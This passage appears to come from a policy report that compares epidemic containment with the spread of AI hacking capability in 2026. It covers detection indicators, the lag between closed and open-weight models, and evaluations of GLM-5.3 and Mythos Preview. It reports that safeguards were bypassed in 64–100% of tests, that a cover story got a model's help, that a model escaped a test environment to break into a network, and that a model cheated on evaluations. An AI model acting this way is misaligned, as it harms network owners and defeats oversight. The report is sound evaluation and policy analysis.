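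Health authorities lose control of a disease when people without symptoms infect others, and an AI developer can similarly lose control of a capability to customers who look legitimate. The developer may also not know that the capability exists. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

Control capacity can also be overwhelmed. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies accused of distillation switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Hugging Face struggles to find and remove models that break its rules. This resembles the overloaded contact-tracing systems that Contreras and colleagues modelled, where each missed case made the next ones harder to catch. But providers use software for much of their detection of suspicious accounts, so they can expand capacity faster than a health department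 can train tracers; Anthropic's reported improvement took months.

### Where it fails

The reproduction number, R0, has no useful equivalent for open-weight AI models. In the simplest epidemic models, R0 is the number of people an infected person infects per day, multiplied by the number of days the person stays infectious. People who download an AI model can keep it indefinitely, so the number of days has no limit, but the daily number is zero for nearly all of them because they never pass the model on. Meanwhile, one developer can supply millions of people. COVID-19 also spread unevenly, but health authorities still got some useful information from an average. For open-weight models, an average would mostly reflect a few companies' decisions that year.

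This is partly good news, since an authority can negotiate with a few companies more easily than it can trace a whole population. It also makes partial measures less effective. Halving everyone's contacts halves R, but persuading half of the capable developers not to publish may only delay the spread.

A disease outbreak dies out as people recover if R, the average number of people each case infects, stays below 1. But people who hold a dangerous model still hold it after it stops spreading. Closed models are different, because the provider can end a customer's access by closing their account.

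An epidemic eventually slows because people who have been infected are harder to infect again. Cyberattacks don't build up immunity in this way. A hospital whose network has been attacked is no safer until someone repairs it, and each repair protects only against the flaw it fixes, while the attacker can use the model to look for others. Waiting therefore helps only if people use the time to improve their defenses, which China did not do well enough against Covid before its 2022 outbreak.

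An open-weight model also spreads faster than a virus. In simulations by Merler and colleagues, authorities had a few days to act even against a fairly transmissible influenza virus, but an open-weight release is available everywhere within the hour. Having the file does not make someone a competent attacker, though. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June 2026 that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. Serious harm may therefore come later than the first downloads, and defenders can use the time in between.

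Finally, an AI model that finds software flaws can also help fix them, whereas a virus is of no use to the people trying to stop it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software while Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking model to them. This supports giving defenders access first, which doesn't require publishing the weights. But a small hospital or a foreign government may not be on the list of trusted defenders, so containing the capability can deprive them of a useful defence. An open-weight model lets them run the same kind of search on their own systems.

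### Detection, and an AI version of θ

For a disease, θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms. The AI counterpart is the share of spread that happens before anyone detects it. If a response then blocks a fraction ε of the rest, the share that gets through is:

1 − ε(1 − θ)

This is the formula from Fraser and colleagues without R0, since there is no chain of infection to bring below 1.

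For distillation, "spread" can mean the data a copier collects. Suppose a provider detects a campaign halfway through and then blocks 95% of the remainder. The copier still gets 52.5% of what it wanted. Raising the blocking to 99% lowers this only to 50.5%, while detecting the campaign a tenth of the way through lowers it to 14.5%. Faster detection is worth much more than better blocking here. (The data aren't all equally valuable, so half of the data may give a copier much more than half of the capability.)

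Detection can be slow. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, traced the earliest activity to the first week of July. Copiers can react quickly, and MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Any measured θ will also be too low because it leaves out undiscovered campaigns.

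With theft, θ is close to 1, since the loss is complete once the thief has the file. With open release, everyone can see the release, but ε is zero, so all of the capability gets through however quickly anyone notices. Detection helps only if tests reveal the capability before publication. Two months after release, a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b will have been downloaded some 6 million times.

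| What health authorities ask | What to ask about an AI capability | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Is R below 1? | No equivalent | No |
| How long since the last new case? | No equivalent, because old copies remain usable | No |
| How much spread happens before detection? | How much do copiers get before a provider notices? | For closed models only |
| Are there cases with no known source? | Has a developer outside existing controls reached the level independently? | Yes |
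| Are there more cases than tracers can handle? | Are there more suspicious accounts, or more capable developers, than staff can follow? | Yes |
| How severe is the illness? | How much harm could one competent user do? | Yes |

The question about unknown sources probably carries over best from disease control to AI. A disease can still realistically be contained while tracers can link each case to an earlier one. The equivalent for an AI capability is having a complete list of the developers who could publish it and some way of influencing each of them. Missing one developer can be enough to make the capability impossible to recall.

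## Which indicators would show that it has spread too far?

Public Health England's triggers of February 2020 were single events, such as the first intensive care patient with no known source of infection. Later that year, many health authorities published numerical thresholds for the spread of COVID-19, which they used mainly to decide when to add or lift restrictions. Some of the same measurements also show whether containment is still working, and a few have rough equivalents for AI.

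### What health authorities measured

WHO's *Considerations for implementing and adjusting public health and social measures* (2020) sorted areas into seven classes. Areas in the lowest class had no new cases for 28 days, those in the second had only imported or sporadic cases, and those in the third had clusters of cases that shared a time, a place and an exposure. The other four classes, CT1 to CT4, covered community transmission. An area entered CT1 when its cases were widely dispersed and many belonged to no known cluster. Rwanda gave up containment at roughly this point in 2009. WHO proposed ranges for four indicators, each averaged over two weeks, to tell the four levels of community transmission apart.

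| Indicator | CT1 | CT2 | CT3 | CT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100,000 people a week | Under 20 | 20 to under 50 | 50 to under 150 | 150 or more |
| Hospital admissions per 100,000 a week | Under 5 | 5 to under 10 | 10 to under 30 | 30 or more |
| Deaths per 100,000 a week | Under 1 | 1 to under 2 | 2 to under 5 | 5 or more |
| Share of tests that are positive | Under 2% | 2% to under 5% | 5% to under 20% | 20% or more |

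Case counts depend heavily on how much testing an authority does. Admissions and deaths are harder to miss, but they come late. WHO wanted test positivity measured at sentinel sites, a fixed set of clinics, because that figure depends little on testing capacity. Positivity across all tests is less reliable, because an authority that tests mainly hospital patients, as the UK did after 12 March 2020, will find a high share positive even if the virus is still rare outside hospitals.

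If the indicators fell into different classes, WHO advised a qualitative review that gave more weight to those that were most reliable locally. WHO then combined the class with the health service's capacity to give a level from 0 to 4. An area with limited capacity was generally one level higher than an area with adequate capacity and the same amount of transmission.

Other authorities set very different thresholds. Public Health Ontario's *Jurisdictional Scan of Frameworks and Epidemiologic Indicators to Inform Public Health Measures* (2020) reviewed 20 jurisdictions, nine of which gave no thresholds. Among the rest, the daily case rate for imposing the strictest measures ranged from 4 to 25 per 100,000 people. Ontario's own "red" level began at 2.5% positivity, which WHO would have placed in CT2. The review suggested that jurisdictions had different goals, and it didn't examine whether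 any of the thresholds had worked. There is therefore little reason to copy the numbers into another field.

### Whether tracing still works

The share of new cases found among people already in quarantine is more useful for deciding on the switch, because it measures containment directly. If tracers found every contact in time, every new case would already be in quarantine. Resolve to Save Lives' *How to create a COVID-19 alert-level system and supporting communication tools* (2020), a guide for countries with few resources, gives bands for this share.

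| Alert level | New cases from quarantined contacts | Tests that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| New normal | 50% or more | Under 5% |
| Moderate | 30 to 49% | 5 to 9% |
| High | 10 to 29% | 10 to 14% |
| Very high | Under 10% | 15% or more |

The worst indicator set the overall level. In the guide's worked example, a state with 9% positivity was on high alert, partly because only 12% of its new cases came from known contacts.

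WHO listed a similar measure without a threshold. It noted that a low share can mean that there are many hidden chains of infection or that staff are investigating cases badly. These problems need different remedies, but in both cases tracing isn't controlling the outbreak. New Brunswick in Canada counted the hidden chains instead and reassessed its alert level if more than three appeared in under six days.

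Marques-Cruz, Nogueira-Leite and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing as an Indicator for Evaluating a Pandemic Situation*, tested whether a fall in the share of cases already in quarantine could serve as a warning that contact tracing was no longer enough in Portugal. Portugal didn't publish this share, so they estimated it by simulation from the number of people in quarantine. They then looked for the threshold that best separated quiet periods from the run-up to a wave. The estimate was below that threshold on about 86% of run-up days, but also on about a third of quiet days. The threshold would have given 4 to 17 days' warning of two of Portugal's lockdowns.

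This supports watching the share, but it doesn't give a usable threshold. The threshold was 1.93 in one version of the simulation and 0.07 in the other, and a share can't be above 1. The estimate also divides by the number of confirmed cases, so it tends to fall when cases rise, even if the tracers are working as well as before.

### The open-weight lag

For AI, researchers most often measure an indicator called the open-weight lag. They give the same tasks to open-weight and closed models, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one, and count the months between them.

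AISI published its first such analysis for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. The tasks ranged from ones for people with little security training to eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. On the 70 tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. Taking over the main network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network result because it has few such networks, which also have no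 defenders.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks into one score. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index in October 2026, with 160 points. The closed models GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 157 and 162, so the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

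*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from when each count stops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Epoch AI counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had come out in August. Counting to the release date, as AISI does, would have given a lag of about four to five months. The hacking lag therefore probably did not grow between July and October, although the published figures make it look that way.

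The lag also depends on the ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability in May 2026, and about seven months for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. An authority worried about hacking therefore shouldn't rely on Raschka's three-month figure.

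Another cause is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks, measuring the lag from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests may understate what open-weight models can do, because testers often keep their questions secret by renting these models from outside companies, which sometimes run them badly.

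The estimates for DeepSeek V4 alone cover most of this range. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*, DeepSeek itself put the model 3 to 6 months behind. AISI estimated five months from narrow hacking tasks. The longest estimate, eight months, covered all abilities and was reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI had included tests that DeepSeek's own report left out, and the model did worse on some of them.

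A model can also get a right answer by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 did so. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model solved a task as well as whether it did.

The lag is most useful as a forecast. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. A planner using AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would have expected an open-weight model to catch up between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored slightly below both on Epoch AI's index, so the forecast would have been about right. AISI had warned against this use because its figures came from earlier and smaller jumps. A lag also can't be measured until the gap has closed, so a capability that open-weight developers find unusually hard won't affect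 the average until they match it.

The indicator of spread is whether an open-weight model has reached the fixed level of capability. The lag between closed and open-weight models helps predict when that will happen, but it doesn't show whether it already has. The lag could be one month when no model of either kind is dangerous, or a year when a dangerous level has long been public.

### How many developers have reached the level

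The number of developers with a capability can rise while every model that has it is still closed, so tracking this number can give warning before any weights are public. An evaluator measures it by choosing a fixed result and counting the companies whose models achieve that result.

In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Four closed models had already completed the 32-step network attack, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, and the two institutes concluded that this ability was no longer exclusive to a small set of models. A harder test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3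 in none. The count can therefore be high for one hacking ability and low for another, so it is of little use unless the evaluator states which level of ability it covers.

Counting models instead of developers exaggerates the spread, since one company may have several models. A developer that copied its model's abilities from a competitor should still count separately, because it can release its weights without the competitor's consent. Each developer's release history also matters, since five companies that have never released the weights of a leading model are less of a concern than one that always does.

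The count also shows whose cooperation an authority would need. In December, Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the frontier and the best Chinese one about three. Stopping only American companies from publishing model weights would therefore not have delayed the spread of that level of general ability.

The count includes only developers whose models someone has tested, which is its main weakness. A company may have an unreleased model well past the level, so the true number is at least as high as the measured one.

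### What a successful attack costs

A capability that costs $1 million to use is available to far fewer people than one that costs $100, even if anyone can download the model. Evaluators can measure the cost per success by dividing the computing cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. A model that costs $50 a run and succeeds once in ten runs costs $500 per success.

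AISI found that open-weight models were much cheaper to use than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are based on advertised prices and tasks that were easy for the models, so they are weak evidence of what an attack near the limit of a model's ability would cost.

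In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) came closer to a real attack. They used an open-weight model to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each in computing, after spending more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation. They spent a similar sum on attacking Chrome, which produced nothing. Both Firefox figures are relevant because anyone who obtains the finished method can skip the preparation and pay only about $1,000 per exploit.

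The budget for a test also affects how capable a model seems. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models' hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks they can handle. One model's rating rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text. A test with a small budget can therefore suggest that a level of ability is out of reach when an attacker with more money or patience could already reach it.

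Another indicator is whether a model with the capability can run on an ordinary computer. Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so they rent them from hosting companies, which could in principle watch for misuse. The companies lose that chance once people can run a capable enough model themselves. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. An authority might therefore have up to a year after a capability first appears in which monitoring by hosts could help. So far, such monitoring seems to help very little, since none of the providers that Ament and colleagues used blocked their work.

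Costs usually fall gradually, which makes them easier to project than release dates, but a published method can cut them suddenly.

### How easily safeguards come off

For closed models, evaluators can test safeguards by trying to get past them and recording how often they succeed. A rising success rate is a useful early indicator because it shows that the provider is losing control but can still act.

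Tests of open-weight models nearly always find weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, though they work for a competitor of the model's developer.

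CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but that is little reassurance because users can remove the safeguards. They may not even need to if they have a plausible cover story. Ament and colleagues, for example, described their work as a security exercise.

### Signs of use by attackers

The most direct evidence is that criminals or states are using the capability. Investigators can look for signs of this use in intrusion reports, the tools attackers leave behind, and the number of previously unknown flaws attackers exploit.

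This evidence tends to come late, and its absence is hard to interpret. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in attacks through unknown flaws by mid-September. He thought this was because criminals were still profiting from flaws that had been public for years. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. Within weeks, many serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks made him less sure, though he largely stood by his view.

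Reports of AI attacks can also make a capability seem more widespread than it is. Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, lists three incidents in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) as evidence that AI now carries out attacks itself. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025. Another involved a model that escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network, so no criminal was using it. The third was a reported operation by suspected Chinese state hackers, who may have access to models that ordinary criminals don't. None of these incidents shows that the capability is widely available. A rise in the number of known software flaws is even weaker evidence, because defenders also use AI to look for them.

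### A combined test

Resolve to Save Lives let the worst indicator set the Covid alert level, which makes sense for restrictions that an authority can lift two weeks later. Giving up containment is harder to reverse, so a false alarm does more harm. Illinois had a rule better suited to such decisions. It tightened restrictions if test positivity kept rising and either hospital admissions were also rising or fewer than 20% of beds were free. Three days in a row at 8% positivity were also enough on their own.

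Requiring two indicators to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose each is as good as the Portuguese indicator, which was below its threshold on 86% of run-up days and 34% of quiet days. If their errors are independent, both will be below their thresholds on 12% of quiet days and 74% of run-up days. AI evaluators often use the same public benchmarks, so their errors aren't independent and a second evaluator's result helps less than in this example. It helps more if the second evaluator uses different tasks.

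A reasonable test for AI is that containment of a named capability level has failed when two conditions hold together:

- An open-weight model has reached the level in tests by at least two groups independent of its developer, using different tasks, a generous budget and the tools an attacker would add.
- A small criminal group could afford a success, counting preparation and failed attempts, on hardware that it can rent or buy without anyone checking what it does.

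The first condition shows that nobody can recall the capability, and the second that people outside well-funded organisations can use it. The test leaves out safeguards because they rarely change the result for an open-weight model. It also doesn't require proof of real attacks, because waiting for proof would use up time that defenders need, and the copies couldn't be recalled anyway.

Other findings justify a smaller response.

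| Finding on its own | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| The open-weight lag is getting shorter | Bringing forward the date by which defences should be ready |
| One high benchmark score | A second test on unpublished tasks |
| Several developers have the capability, but all keep their weights private | Negotiating with them, and preparing for a release |
| Users keep getting past a closed model's safeguards | Restricting access until the provider fixes the problem |
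| One confirmed AI attack | Finding out which model the attacker used and how they got it |

The July results for Kimi K3 show how the test would work. The model had reached the level for attacks on small, weakly defended networks, though it succeeded in only one of ten attempts. If each attempt cost $85, as AISI's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 did, a success would cost about $850 plus preparation, which many criminals could afford. Only a second, independent test was missing, so once the weights were public, an authority should have treated containment of that ability as very probably lost. Kimi K3 had failed all 41 attempts to take control of a modern browser, so containment of that ability was not yet lost.

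## What happened when AI hacking ability spread in 2026?

In early April 2026, Anthropic had the only known AI model that could build a working exploit for well-protected software, such as a modern browser, without human help. By the end of August, anyone could download a model with much the same ability. This period makes a good test case because developers, government testing centres and independent researchers all measured the ability as it spread.

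### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company expected other models to gain similar hacking abilities eventually. Glasswing was therefore a containment measure meant to give defenders time for mitigation, though nobody knew how long they would have.

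People warned that the ability would cause serious harm if it spread, and Lambert later collected some of the warnings. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Chmura made the most specific forecast, which was that over the following months attackers would exploit more known flaws that users had not yet patched, raising the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches.

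Anthropic's decision covered only its own model. In June, OpenAI made its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restrictive, and it outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios also noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closed, so the companies could still decide who used them and for what.

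### GLM-5.2 and the case for June

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench to measure how well the model builds exploits. The test, which evaluators later gave to Kimi K3, covers 41 known Chrome flaws. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the official fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each step, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code.

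GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused an exploit-building task.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that this release mattered more than Mythos. In his view, no single task holds back most cybercriminals, but a privately run AI agent could help them with many tasks at once. They could leave the agent to break into a network and spread through it, checking in occasionally. A column in Lawfare that summer called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

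Saxe may well be right that general help with hacking could not be withdrawn from 16 June onward. But building exploits for hardened software takes more ability, and GLM-5.2 was not close to Mythos Preview at that. Anthropic later tested whether models could take full control of a program, and GLM-5.2 did not succeed in any of the 100 tasks. Kimi K3 did not close the gap in July either, although CAISI found that it had improved on GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench.

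### Z.ai gives two weeks' notice

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model's hacking abilities, and only in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

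Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the base model of GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, but got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

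This is a problem for anyone hoping to contain such abilities by controlling who can train the largest models. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another developer with considerable skill, plenty of computing power and suitable practice tasks could in principle have trained them further and got a similar result, without needing a new base model.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was level with the best American models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitGym, which tests the ability to build exploits, it completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

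OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. But Kimi K3 was weaker than GLM-5.3, so its failure was little evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do.

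Two weeks' notice was useful, but it could not contain the capability. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

### What the assessments found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and Anthropic published its own on 29 September, and the two seem to disagree. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models, as Vonk reports in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best was 44.4%. Anthropic found it almost as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

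Vonk attributes the difference to scoring. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The choice of comparison model matters at least as much, because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models available in September, while Anthropic compared it with a model from April. To find out whether a fixed level of ability has spread, an authority needs the comparison with the April model.

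The gap between 50 and 56 is also small enough to be chance. In Anthropic's second test, the 100 tasks in which GLM-5.2 scored zero, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%, a difference that is again too small to separate them.

| Model | Type | ExploitBench, run by CAISI | ExploitBench, run by Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% | 32.2% |
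| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 61.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Not reported | 78.0% |

CAISI's figures support Anthropic's conclusion that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close, but they do not show that GLM-5.3 is better, because CAISI may have counted attempts differently in July and September. This support is helpful because Anthropic has a commercial interest. As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic's assessment ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors.

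Anthropic's staff also tried GLM-5.3 on more realistic work. One researcher had it examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

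Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Some of these techniques are impossible when the provider runs the model. That stops an attacker just as well as training would, but Claude's training did not have to withstand those techniques, so the comparison is slightly less favorable to closed models than it seems.

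Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai said it had spent two weeks strengthening its safeguards. Vonk thinks both statements can be true, because users could remove whatever Z.ai added. Modified versions were online within days.

In late October, the security company Irregular published results from 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, and it refused nothing, according to Pogorelec. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3 also found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, but its memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. High scores for finding flaws in well-known software may therefore overstate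 how well it would do on unfamiliar code. The simulated attacks are better evidence because the model had to get through a network one stage at a time.

### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI's experiment, published on 30 October, came closest to showing what an ordinary criminal could do with GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money who knew only what was public on the day each browser version came out. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt.

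GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer, and stolen login data could then give access to some of their online accounts. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from repairs that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published before they reached users. Security specialists call this delay the "patch gap". In the past, few attackers could exploit it because the work took so much time and expertise.

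The cost of about $1,000 per successful attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A successful ransomware gang could afford even the full $100,000.

Epoch AI spent about as much attacking Chrome and failed. It does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was due out within days. Anthropic's $20.40 exploit is consistent with this failure because it used a flaw that was already known, while Epoch AI was attacking current versions.

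The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making similar attacks harder. Lambert added that an attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page. A working exploit is only one part of a crime, and criminals without AI have long had to work out the other parts too.

### Flaws found, flaws exploited and damage done

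In October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including ones in the software-development platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert described the rise in recorded flaws as exponential and expected it to take a long time to level off.

The number of flaws found mainly reflects how hard people are looking. The flaws were already in the software, and it is usually better for a defender to find one than for nobody to. The counts are also hard to compare. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper behind the CyberGym benchmark, in which people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws in August, but the company had disclosed details of only 53.

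The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better guide to danger than the share they exploit, because the number can grow while the share stays the same. If attackers exploit 1% of known flaws and the total rises from 10,000 to 20,000, the number they exploit rises from 100 to 200.

It is less clear whether exploitation grew in 2026. Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws by mid-September, but the October disclosures came later. Lambert noted an uptick in reported hacks in October. Such reports do not show whether the attackers used newly found flaws, let alone AI.

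The damage is even harder to measure. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert mentions both but is wary of treating Binance as evidence of a change, since thieves have been robbing cryptocurrency companies for years. Researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but Axios reported the attack in August, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

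Blanco noted in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is less reassuring than it would be for a closed model, whose provider can check its records, because a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented hardware may leave nothing that identifies the model. So there is little public evidence of how much of the damage in 2026 came from open-weight AI.

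### Would an open release in April have been fine?

Lambert went further on 6 October, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. He thought a Mythos release would have led to more cyberattacks, but by accelerating an existing problem.

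This argument is weak because defenses had already improved when GLM-5.3 arrived. Glasswing's members had spent months searching critical software with Mythos Preview, and other defenders had been using the strongest closed models. September's events are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened in April, just as Australia's Omicron wave is a poor guide to what COVID-19 would have done there before vaccines. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

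The strength of this objection depends on how much safer those months made people. Epoch AI could still break into every new version of Firefox in September and October, so defenders had not used their head start to close the most obvious gaps. If defences were nearly as weak in September as in April, the quiet after GLM-5.3's release supports Lambert's case more strongly than it first appears to.

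He qualified his argument on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures. He largely stood by it but said he was "nervous about it" and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive, forced change in how it works, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought people are good at muddling through.

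Lambert also thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders, and at least one good example supports this. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because safeguards prevented leading American models from helping.

Wiblin's and Mowshowitz's April warnings have not been tested, because criminals did not get Mythos that month. If read as predictions about any model of that level, they look too strong so far. Anthropic's "could be severe" was too cautious to be proved wrong. Chmura's forecast has some support, because an Epoch AI experiment showed how cheaply a model can exploit flaws that users have not yet patched. The experiment does not show that criminals did the same, and the large-scale disruption she feared had not clearly followed.

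### When containment ended

The ability to build exploits at Mythos Preview's level was contained until around 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. It took time to establish this date.

| Date | Event | What an authority could conclude |
|---|---|---|
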